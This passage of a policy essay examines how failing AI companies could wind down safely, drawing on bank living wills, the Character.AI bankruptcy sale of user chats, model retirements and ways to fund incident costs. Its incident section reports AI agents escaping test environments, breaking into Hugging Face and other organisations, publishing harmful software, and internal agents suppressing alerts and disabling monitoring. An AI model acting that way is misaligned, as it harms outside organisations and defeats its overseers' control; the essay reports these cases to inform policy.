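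Managers may also wait too long to start the wind-down. If a company has $100m in cash, loses $20m a month, and needs $60m for an orderly closure, it has to begin within two months. Its shareholders may prefer to keep going in the hope of new investment, because they will probably get nothing from a closure. A secured wind-down fund protects the money, but somebody still has to decide to use it while enough staff remain to do the work.

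One remedy is to share the power to start a wind-down. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line stop it. A regulator or the fund's trustee could have a similar power, though a mistaken shutdown could also be harmful. It would make sense to let either of them order reversible steps, such as closing sign-ups, but to let only a court or regulator order the destruction of the weights.

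In a Chapter 7 liquidation, the trustee takes charge regardless of the company's succession plan. The trustee may never have run a computer service and will need a technical deputy immediately. The plan could name an outside firm for this role, paid a retainer from the fund. Frimpong also wants a named officer to be responsible for any risks that remain after withdrawal, but recognises that organisations avoid naming one because doing so creates evidence against them. Frimpong therefore expects the checklist to work only if regulators or large customers require it and people who report problems honestly get some legal protection.

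### What no plan can do for open weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because its restrictions are largely unenforceable on downloaded copies. The developer of such a model can still close its own hosted version, remove the official download page and ask large cloud companies to stop offering the model, but it can't cancel the credentials of agents that other people have built on their own copies.

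A licence gives the developer a little more control. Baker Donelson notes that licences for widely used open-weight models often allow continued use only if the user follows certain restrictions. But the owner must be willing to sue to enforce them, and a trustee with no prospect of recovering money rarely will be. A licence also won't deter someone who plans to commit a crime with the model.

Support also has no natural end date. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people can find ways to make a model more capable long after its release, for example by connecting it to new tools. A model that was harmless when downloaded in 2026 might be part of something more dangerous in 2029. The plan therefore has to set an end date for the support the fund pays for, even though people may still be using the model by then.

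A hosted model can fall into the same category if someone steals its weights. In the scenario that ended in complete closure, the attackers used another company's leaked model to get past the filters. Poor security during one company's wind-down could thus create work for its competitors.

### Living wills for banks

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, large banks have had to write plans, known as living wills, for how they could fail without damaging the wider financial system. Zhang (2026) explains in *Too Scared to Use* that a plan must set out the bank's ownership structure, assets, debts and main trading partners, and who has a claim on its collateral. It must also identify "critical operations", whose interruption would threaten financial stability. If regulators find a plan not credible and the bank fails to fix it, they can restrict the bank's growth or eventually make it sell parts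 of the business.

Much of this would carry over to AI. A developer could list the lenders with claims on its weights and chips, the cloud contracts it depends on, and the customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous. The biggest banks also plan for only the parent company to enter the failure process, while the subsidiaries that serve customers keep operating. An AI developer could put its service, its licences and enough cash to close safely into a subsidiary that doesn't guarantee the parent's debts, though lenders would probably charge the parent more for loans.

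Preparing living wills cost between $500,000 and $105m a year per institution in the first three years, according to a government audit that Zhang cites. Supporters argue that the effort makes banks simplify themselves and take fewer risks. Zhang doubts that this effect is large, because revising an old plan is much cheaper than writing the first one. The case for drafting plans is somewhat better for AI companies, since a register of weights and credentials is useful for everyday security even if the company never fails.

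### Why the plans went unused in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank submitted a living will in 2022. A run began on Wednesday, March 8, 2023, and regulators closed the bank that Friday. By Sunday they had promised to protect all its depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, and the Federal Reserve had created an emergency lending programme for the whole banking system. Protecting the bank's depositors cost the deposit insurance fund about $20bn.

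Zhang gives two explanations. A living will deals with one bank at a time, so it can't calm a panic that is spreading to others. Regulators in a crisis are also reluctant to try an untested method when rescues have worked before, especially when rich and well-connected depositors are demanding a rescue.

Silicon Valley Bank fits the argument less well than Zhang suggests. Its assets of about $200bn were below the $250bn threshold for the main Dodd-Frank plans, and it had written its plan under a separate rule for insured banks. One option in that plan was to sell the whole bank. Regulators did move its deposits to a temporary "bridge" bank and then sold much of the business to First Citizens. Their larger departure from the plan was to protect all deposits.

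Credit Suisse is stronger evidence. The Swiss regulator had declared Credit Suisse's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement" a year before the bank collapsed. The authorities still arranged a takeover by UBS, its largest rival, instead of using the plans, because they worried about how markets would react to the planned method and whether they could carry it out. The central bank provided $108bn of support for the takeover, and the government guaranteed UBS against some losses.

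An AI regulator could be similarly tempted to arrange a last-minute sale to a rival, and users might well prefer that. But a hurried sale could skip the checks on who gets the weights, and developers who expect a rescue will put less effort into their plans. If investors abandoned several AI companies at once, the companies' plans could also fail together, because each plan might rely on moving customers to one of the other companies.

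### Testing a plan before it is needed

Zhang proposes that Congress lower the threshold for banks' Dodd-Frank plans from $250bn to about $25bn, to give regulators practice with failures that are serious but unlikely to threaten the whole economy. A rule for AI could likewise cover mid-sized developers, which are more likely to fail than the leading ones.

AI companies can also practise when they retire old models, while the business is still running. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the model's retirement on January 5, 2026 as the first to go through the company's full retirement process. A regulator could require developers to use a retirement to test parts of the wind-down plan, such as cancelling agents' credentials and restoring a stored copy of the weights. The test would be easy because the company would still have its staff and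 a newer model to offer. A separate drill could exclude the usual managers and have the named successor close a test service.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also wants firms to test their plans. Its *Resolution requirements* (2024) obliges firms that run pensions dashboards, which let people see their pensions online, to prepare a wind-down plan and keep it up to date. According to the Payments Association's *Wind-down planning for payments services providers and electronic money institutions*, a payment firm's plan should include the triggers for closure, an assessment of its effects, and the firm's dependence on other companies in its group.

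The 2022 review found widespread weaknesses in planning, even among large firms. Many assumed they would begin closing with their usual amount of cash, though a shortage of cash might be the reason for closing. Others overlooked how long it could take to sell assets. In the FCA's hypothetical example, a firm's cash falls from £75.4m to £4m before asset sales raise it to £36m. The firm ends up only £39.4m poorer, but a fund of that size would run out halfway through the wind-down. An AI company that expected to pay for its run-off by selling its model weights could make the same mistake.

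The FCA praised firms that kept separate cash for closure and modelled their payments day by day for the first two weeks. It also warned that, even when the cash is in a separate account, a bank that has lent to the firm and holds the account may be entitled to take the money to cover the loan. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps its reserve as prepaid credit with a cloud company could lose that credit if it also owes the company money.

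The review was based on plans and discussions with firms, so it can't show how well good plans work in a real closure. But it suggests that an AI regulator shouldn't accept a plan just because it is complete on paper. The regulator should see the cash forecast, check who can actually use the fund, and watch the company carry out part of the shutdown.

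## What users need when an AI service closes

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, told its users that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that the app had roughly 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, who spent about two hours a day on it. The company's court papers show in detail what users face when a large AI service fails, though it was not a frontier developer.

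Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed high legal costs, the company's struggle to become profitable, and investors' worries about litigation. Families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to their children's suicides and self-harm, and 46 states and territories were investigating it.

### The filing and the first bid

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said the app would stay open during the sale but would close if nobody made an offer to keep it running. Subscriptions stayed active, billing did not change, and users could still export their data or delete their accounts. The company said it intended to warn subscribers before changing any paid features, but it did not promise a minimum notice period.

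If a trust had held a secured fund large enough for a 90-day wind-down, the company could have promised users on the first day that the app would stay open until at least January 10, whether or not a buyer appeared. The fund would not have prevented the bankruptcy, because it would not have resolved the lawsuits or made the company profitable.

The day after filing, the company asked the court for permission to pay up to $2.5m in old bills from the vendors that stored its data and ran its platform. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo 2026), an article on the trade news site PPC Land, reports that the company considered these vendors irreplaceable. Bankruptcy law stops a supplier from ending a contract just because its customer has filed, but it doesn't oblige the supplier to work for free. A fund outside the estate could pay such bills directly. The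 $2.5m was for past work, so it's a poor guide to what several more months of service would have cost.

According to the same court papers, the company had about 163 million current and past users. It didn't think they were creditors entitled to formal notice, and it called contacting them all "cost-prohibitive", even by email. It told them through its blog and app instead. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand messages, emailing every user once would cost $163,000. Formal court notices may cost more, and many addresses will be out of date, but a wind-down fund could easily cover this sort of bill.

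Disney made the first bid, a year after sending the company a cease-and-desist letter for using its characters without permission. It offered $20m for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, excluding the app, the brand and the users' chats. Disney was the "stalking horse", a bidder that sets a minimum price before the auction and usually receives a fee if it loses. Its fee was $700,000, and a rival for the same assets had to offer at least $21.7m, according to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*.

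If Disney had been the only bidder, the creditors would have shared $20m and the app would still have closed. A secured fund would have helped users most in that case.

States also objected that Disney would keep Character.ai's former chief executive and staff even if another bidder won (Rijo, 2026, *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*). Retention bonuses from a wind-down fund might not have been enough to persuade them to stay.

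### The dispute over a privacy ombudsman

Selling the app meant handing over people's conversations. On October 27 the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the court for a consumer privacy ombudsman. An ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect people's privacy and how to limit the harm, but cannot block the sale.

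*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes the US Trustee's reasons. The privacy policy was "ambiguous", and the company had updated it on July 1, while it was already trying to sell its assets. When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them it would share nothing without their explicit permission. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia backed the request two days later.

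Character.AI replied that the law didn't require an ombudsman because the company's policy allowed the transfer. According to the news summary *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company also told the court that it was seriously short of cash and couldn't support a much longer process. It was willing to accept an ombudsman under appropriate circumstances.

At a hearing on October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon "strongly encouraged" the company to consider an appointment but did not require one. He also indicated that he would overrule the objections to the bidding rules. The company's revised schedule moved the auction from November 23 to December 1. The court later ordered an appointment. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice, announced on November 18 that the US Trustee had chosen a data privacy expert.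 Her task covered user accounts, chats, other sensitive information and the AI assets.

That left her 15 days before the sale hearing, then set for December 3, and the law requires only seven. But under the court-approved schedule in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), most objections to the sale were due the day she was appointed, six days before bids closed. People generally had to object on privacy grounds before they could read her advice or know who all the bidders were.

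A secured fund would have weakened the company's argument about cash. Suppose the app lost $500,000 a week and a proper review needed four more weeks (both figures are invented). With $2m in trust for this purpose, the judge could have allowed the extra time without risking a sudden shutdown. Creditors would still have wanted a quick sale, because an app loses value as its users leave. It would also still have been unclear whether the privacy policy allowed the transfer and whether users had understood it.

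Judges can appoint an ombudsman even when a company's policy allows the sale. The cryptocurrency lender Celsius went bankrupt in 2022 and planned to sell the financial data of about 600,000 customers. It made much the same argument as Character.AI, but the judge still appointed an ombudsman. A privacy policy is weak evidence of consent because almost every online company now reserves the right to transfer data in a sale, and few users read the clause.

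Appointing an ombudsman seldom decides the outcome. In the 23andMe case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held a two-day evidentiary hearing, considered the ombudsman's recommendations and the remaining states' objections, and approved the sale. The bankruptcy estate normally pays the ombudsman's fees. If a wind-down fund paid them instead, a company and its creditors would have one less reason to resist the appointment.

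### The auction and the children's accounts

In mid-November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made an opening bid for the app itself, offering $10m in cash and agreeing to take on some liabilities. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without asking users again, and that the deal's promises about users' privacy would end at closing.

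In October, the states had set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that Character.AI's standard contract for bidders contained none of them and sold everything "as is". Any protection therefore had to come from the court's order, ordinary privacy law or the buyer's goodwill. International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reports that by late November, 42 attorneys general were asking the court to stop the sale of chat histories.

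Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of more than $32m. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7m, so more than $7m of the bid was not cash. Disney won its licence for $20m. The Smirks and Pangs purchase includes the AI models and 21 million user accounts, about 9 million more than the app had monthly users. Many owners of dormant accounts may never have seen a notice posted in the app.

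Existing Character.AI users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the terms described in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A backup bidder can take over if the deal fails. Both sales still need court approval. The judge is due to consider them on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close them around December 31. If they close then, the app will have kept running for 80 days after the bankruptcy filing.

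The accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. This protects children from having their conversations sold, but for them the sale amounts to a closure. Perhaps 2 million children could lose their characters and chat histories while adults keep theirs. The company didn't say in its announcement how much warning the children would get or whether it would delete their data. A fund could pay for a separate run-off for these users, with time to save what they want and someone to contact for help.

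The exclusion also depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. A 15-year-old who signed up as an adult may be transferred with the adults unless the company has otherwise identified the account as a minor's. More money could pay for better age checks, though these often require collecting more personal data.

Leaving out the accounts also doesn't remove what the models may have learned from them. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that models can retain personal information from their training data and that people can sometimes extract it. In their November 20 objection, the states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made companies destroy algorithms built on improperly obtained data.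 In 2022, for example, the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any models built from the data of children under 13 in its Kurbo programme.

Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. The company told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied, so a review looks feasible. But if the review found that the main models depended on unlawfully collected chats, destroying those models might end the service that adults want to keep. A fund could pay for the review and perhaps for temporary use of a substitute model. The judge would still have to decide whether the children's privacy or the adults' access should come first.

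EPIC's *AI Weekly* quotes Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calling bankruptcy "kind of a 'get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge' situation". This is an overstatement, because the states and the US Trustee obtained an ombudsman and the company excluded children's accounts. But users got these protections only because government lawyers fought for them at short notice, and 42 attorneys general might not have acted if a smaller company had failed.

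The buyer could also fail, as some buyers of old wells have. Under a wind-down rule, the seller's fund should stay in place until the buyer has posted its own.

### Losing a service without a sale

Builder.ai, a London company that built and ran apps for other firms, collapsed in May 2025 after a lender seized $37m from its accounts, and then went into liquidation. A shop whose ordering app depended on Builder.ai needed the app's source code, its customer database, and somewhere else to run them. If the $37m had been in a trust that the lender couldn't reach, it could have paid for servers and engineers while customers moved.

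Even with that money, a customer without a right to its code might have had to start again. Some software buyers deal with this through escrow, in which an outside firm holds a copy of the code and releases it if the supplier fails. The copy must be recent, and someone must have tested that it runs. AI customers could ask for their instructions, settings and connecting code on the same terms. They are less likely to get the model, because releasing its weights carries the same security risks as selling them.

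OpenAI was not short of money when it retired GPT-4o. On August 7, 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, after giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

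These users lost the model's particular way of talking, though they kept their accounts and old conversations and had newer, more capable models available. No fund could have supplied a replacement, because only OpenAI had the weights. Longer notice would have helped some of them adjust. The first removal also suggests that a developer may not know how much a model matters to its users until it takes the model away.

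Even a solvent company that wants to keep a model running may have to stop. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. If a developer in that position had $60m in trust for a wind-down, it could not lawfully spend any of it running the forbidden model. The money could pay for engineers to help customers switch, but only after those customers had lost the service.

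When an AI service closes, preparation matters more to its users than money. Suppose a hospital uses a developer's newest model to summarise patient records. If it has already tested an older model from the same developer, it can switch to that one the same day. The older model would be no use if the developer went bankrupt and closed everything, so the hospital would be safer if it had also tested a rival's model. Neither would help if an order covered every model above a certain level of ability, so the hospital also needs staff who can still write the summaries themselves.

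A government that orders a withdrawal could let a few critical users continue for several days if the danger is low enough. It should also tell the developer what to do with users' data. If the service may return, deleting everyone's settings immediately would do needless damage.

### What users need and who can provide it

These cases suggest seven needs. A fund can pay for part of each, but each also depends on something money alone won't provide.

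| Need | What a fund can pay for | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Emails, in-app messages and a help desk | A minimum notice period and working contact details |
| Run-off period | Servers, security and staff | Cloud contracts that survive a bankruptcy, and legal permission to operate |
| Export of data and settings | Download tools and help using them | Formats that other services can read, and a right to take the material |
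| Deletion | Engineers and an outside check | Clear rules on what to delete and what to keep as evidence |
| Substitute model | Testing and moving | A similar model with a compatible interface |
| Refunds | Unused subscriptions and credits | Records of who paid, and a right to claim from the fund |
| Support for vulnerable users | Trained staff and links to crisis services | A way to find those users without intruding on their privacy |

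Users need notice that reaches them and gives them enough time to move. A blog post may be enough for somebody who opens an app every day, but a business customer needs a message to a named person who can approve the cost of moving. Two weeks is plenty for a student who uses a chatbot to check grammar, while a bank may need months to approve a new supplier. Since no single minimum would suit both, a rule could set a basic period and let critical customers contract for more.

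The length of the run-off largely determines its cost. A developer could save money by closing a consumer service in two stages, first turning off the model and then leaving old chats open for reading and downloading. Keeping text online costs little compared with running a large model. This would suit people who want their records, but would be of little use to a business that needs live answers.

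Character.AI's users could download their data, but a transcript doesn't include the model that produced a character's replies. A user could paste the character's description into another service and get a similar character or a noticeably different one. Business customers may need to export their standing instructions, test cases, connections to other software, and any custom version of the model they paid for. A custom version often consists of changes to one particular set of weights, and is then useless to a customer who can't run those weights.

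A customer has to test a substitute to find out whether it works. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort 10,000 letters a month, and the model gets 98 percent right. A replacement with the same kind of interface takes a day to connect but gets only 95 percent right, because the insurer wrote its instructions for the old model. That means 300 more mistakes a month until someone rewrites and retests the instructions. A fund could pay for this work for the most critical customers. For everyone else, the developer could publish its interface in a form that rivals can copy, which would cost little if the developer did it from the start.

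Deleting user data is harder when the company is being sued, because a court may need chats as evidence that a user wants erased. The developer could keep disputed records with the logs it stores for investigators and delete the rest on a fixed date. An independent party should then confirm the deletion, since a company that is closing has little reason to protect its reputation. Users must be able to download their chats before any are deleted.

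Whether users get refunds depends partly on who else the company owes. If a user pays $240 for a year and the service closes after three months, the company owes $180. US bankruptcy law gives individuals who prepaid for personal services priority over ordinary unsecured creditors, up to $3,800 each. Business customers get no such priority. If unsecured creditors recover 5% of what they are owed, a company with $50,000 in unused credits gets $2,500 back.

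A wind-down fund could pay refunds in full, but large refunds might use up the money for the run-off. If a $20m fund had to return $15m in prepaid credits, only $5m would be left to keep the service open. Holding refund money in a separate account that grows with each prepayment would be safer. A developer could also stop selling annual plans once it starts looking for a rescuer. Character.AI left its billing unchanged when it filed, so money kept coming in, but customers went on paying a company that might soon close.

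Support for dependent users is the least developed of these needs. Character.AI linked to a page of support resources in its bankruptcy announcement, which is a reasonable first step, but a person who has talked to a character for two hours a day may need more than a link. The company could show the closing date inside each conversation, stop characters from pleading with users to stay, and provide trained people to respond to signs of crisis. Because there is little experience of what works, psychologists should help write this part of the plan before anyone needs it.

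A longer run-off isn't always better for users. Families and regulators alleged that Character.AI's chatbots harmed the children who used them most. A fund required to keep every feature open for 90 days would have paid to continue the conduct they complained about. For such users, the regulator might turn off the chats at once and spend the money on human support and access to saved records.

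## Who pays when an AI incident outlasts the company

An AI incident can harm people who never used the developer's service, and they may not discover the harm until after the developer has closed. Suppose an agent breaks into a payroll company's computers while working on a task for somebody else. In the emergency response, somebody has to find every system the agent entered, cancel the passwords and keys it took, and warn the payroll company and its clients. Then somebody has to restore the damaged systems, which can mean rebuilding servers and correcting thousands of records. Workers whose wages arrived late or whose bank details leaked then claim compensation.

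The emergency response is the most urgent of these costs, because a stolen password can do damage until somebody cancels it. It is also the easiest to plan for, since much of the work is the same whatever the agent did. Compensation depends on how much people lost and how much of that loss a court blames on the agent, and settling those questions can take years.

### Why an incident is harder to fund than a well

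An oil well will almost certainly need plugging one day. The regulator knows where it is, most of the damage stays nearby, and the cost falls within a known range. A company with 1,000 wells that cost $70,000 each to plug will owe about $70m, and a $70m bond would cover it.

Now suppose an AI developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a $7bn incident (invented figures). The expected cost is also $70m. But a $70m fund would probably never pay out, and if the incident happened, the fund would cover only 1 percent of the cost.

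Pooling helps when many members face separate risks. If 100 such developers each paid in $70m, they would have $7bn, enough for one incident, but there would be about a one-in-four chance of two or more, which the pool could not cover. There are far fewer than 100 frontier developers, and five paying the same amount would raise only $350m. Their risks are also not separate, because a weakness in a widely used tool or training method could affect several developers at once.

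The victims of an AI incident are also harder to find, because an agent can enter systems in several countries within hours and the owners may not notice. The damage has no obvious upper limit, unlike the damage from a mine or well.

### The break-ins disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, two leading developers disclosed that their models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers (OpenAI, 2026).

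California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. He alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack and that it lasted about two and a half days (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity, but Bonta's complaint, citing OpenAI's own account, alleges that the company learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face had already stopped the intruders and begun its investigation by the time the two companies' security teams spoke.

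OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The earliest incident happened in April, so it went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third on July 30.

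In one of these incidents, the damage spread well beyond the intended target. A model published harmful software on PyPI, a public library of code, where it stayed for about an hour. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model had no information about.

The list of victims can keep growing for months. By late July, OpenAI had identified four accounts on outside services that its models had used during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more from other tests. By November, according to Bonta's complaint, it had warned dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems. Some of those agents had reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If OpenAI had closed in August, some of those organisations might never have received a warning.

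### Who did the work and paid for it

Hugging Face handled the first response with its own staff and AI models. OpenAI then worked with it on the investigation, brought in outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike, and contacted the owners of other affected services. Anthropic offered to help its victims with repairs, while PyPI's own security systems removed the harmful software. Neither developer published a cost or mentioned compensation in its announcement.

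Victims therefore bore part of the emergency cost even though both developers were solvent and willing to help. If the developers had been bankrupt, the victims would have had to do nearly all the work themselves, without the developers' records of what their agents had done. Bonta's complaint also lists incidents at RubyGems, a code library run by a nonprofit, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which is itself a nonprofit.

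Anthropic found its three incidents within two days because it had kept the transcripts and still had people who could interpret them. A bankruptcy trustee without transcripts might not find such incidents, however much it spent. A wind-down plan should therefore include a final search of the agents' logs before the technical staff leave. Every closing developer would need this search, whether or not anything had gone wrong, so the wind-down fund can include money for it.

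Responsibility may also be divided between a developer and its contractor. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) explains that an outside contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in which Claude escaped. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. If a developer in this position went out of business, its victims could seek compensation from the contractor instead, but the contractor would probably blame the developer and might have few assets.

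### What the authorities are doing

The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

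Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. A developer with $1bn in sales could owe $30m, but that money would not go to the organisations whose systems its agents had entered. If the developer had already failed and was being liquidated under Chapter 7 in the US, it would probably never pay the fine, because fines that don't compensate anyone for a loss rank behind ordinary unsecured claims.

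Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged conduct, and pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would total only $200,000. They could be far higher if it counted every user OpenAI allegedly misled about its testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

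In its press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The lawsuit may lead to safer testing, but it would not set money aside for future victims.

California has made it easier to hold developers liable. A state law in force since January stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A legal nonprofit is relying on the law in a separate case against OpenAI, which calls that suit "completely without merit". But the law doesn't help a victim collect damages from a developer that can't pay.

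### Incidents that happen before deployment

All the break-ins that the two companies disclosed in July happened during testing. The more capable of the OpenAI models involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and one of the three Claude models was also for internal research. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported more unauthorised actions by agents during security tests.

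A wind-down duty that began when a company deployed a model to the public would not cover incidents like these. A startup could spend a year testing an agent, cause a serious break-in and go bankrupt before releasing a product, without ever having to set money aside. An established developer would already have a fund for its released models, but the fund's terms might exclude harm from unreleased ones.

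The same gap may affect the European investigations. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts dispute whether the Commission can apply it to these tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Agents that a company uses only for its own work raise a similar problem. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. To cover incident costs, the duty would therefore have to start before a developer first tests any model that could do serious harm outside the company, whether or not the public can use it.

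### What insurers will cover

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives two reasons insurers do not cover extreme AI catastrophes. Insurers have no stable record of past losses to price from, and a single disaster could exceed any one insurer's capital and strain its reinsurers. Ordinary insurance is better suited to smaller, more frequent losses, such as copyright claims.

Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other companies, including Munich Re and Armilla, sell policies designed for AI failures. A business whose AI agent ruins a client's records could therefore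 have good cover or none, depending on its policy's wording.

Insurers have offered only small amounts of cover for AI risks. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300m of cover, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. The market may have changed since, but $300m would be only 1.5 percent of the $20bn that Trout took as the limit for commercial insurers.

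Liability policies for technology companies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a company's closure can leave later claims uninsured. Suppose a developer caused a break-in in April, closed in June and let its policy lapse. A victim who learned of the break-in in July would have no policy to claim on, even though the developer was paying premiums when the damage occurred.

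Companies can buy an extension, called tail cover, that allows claims to be made for several more years. If the last annual premium was $5m and six years of tail cover cost twice that (invented figures), a wind-down fund would need $10m to buy it. This could be good value if it kept a $200m policy available to victims, though legal defence costs often count against the policy limit, so victims might not get the full amount. The developer should agree the price of the extension while it is still healthy, because an insurer has little reason to offer good terms to a company that is about to close.

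### Other ways to raise the money

Several proposals would extend ordinary insurance or replace it. They differ most in who pays once the developer has gone.

| Proposal | Who pays in | What triggers payment | If the developer has already closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk bond | Investors, whom the developer pays interest | An event that the developer defined before selling the bond | Pays if the event occurs before the bond ends |
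| AI catastrophe bond | Investors, whom the developer pays interest | A court award, a measurable event or a total of industry losses | Pays if the trigger occurs before the bond ends |
| Strict liability with insurance | The developer, through premiums | A judgment or settlement | The insurer pays if the policy still covers the claim |
| Shared residual liability | Other frontier developers | Damages above what the responsible developer can pay | The other developers pay |
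| Guarantee scheme | All developers, through regular premiums | A member's insolvency | The scheme pays each victim up to a cap |
| AI superfund | The industry, through a levy | An incident that needs cleaning up | The fund pays and may pursue whoever is responsible |
| Government indemnity | Developers, through fees, and then taxpayers | Losses too large for private insurance | The government pays |

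#### Bonds sold to investors

The first two proposals use "bond" in the investor's sense, meaning a loan. They copy the catastrophe bonds that insurers sell to share the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined disaster occurs, some or all of the money goes to victims and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends, typically after three to five years. A developer's bankruptcy doesn't reduce the money already in the entity, so the bond is more reliable than the developer's own promise to pay.

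In an AI risk bond, the interest rate is supposed to reward safety. Suppose a safe investment turns each dollar into *r* dollars after a year. The bond turns it into *R* dollars unless the disaster occurs, with probability *p*, in which case the investor loses everything. An investor who is neutral about risk will accept the bond if

*(1 − p) · R = r*

If *r* is 1.04 and *p* is 2 percent, the developer must offer about 6.1 percent interest. If better safety work cuts *p* to 1 percent, about 5.1 percent is enough. On a $100m bond, that saves the developer roughly $1.1m a year, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on the safety work. Cautious investors would demand more interest in both cases, but they would accept a lower rate from a developer that let auditors examine its systems, because they would worry less about an extreme outcome.

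The bond's weak point is its trigger, which the developer writes. A narrow trigger makes the bond safer for investors, because they lose their money only when the trigger is met. Supporters expect investors to demand more interest if the trigger is narrow or vague, but that might hold only for a vague one. A bond that paid only after a court had attributed 1,000 deaths to the model would be cheap to issue and useless to a company in Hugging Face's position. A regulator would have to set a minimum trigger on the victims' behalf.

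AI Frontiers suggests three kinds of trigger for its AI catastrophe bonds. Court awards are accurate but slow. Measurable events, such as an agent gaining access to resources above a set limit, allow faster payment but are hard to define well. Using total losses across the industry avoids arguments about whose model was at fault but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. The proposal also allows a combination in which a measurable failure moves the money into escrow and a court later releases it.

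These triggers only help if someone finds the incident before the bond ends. A bond that ended in June would have returned its investors' money before Anthropic discovered its April break-in. A bond for a closing developer would need to hold the money for a year or two after the last model stopped running.

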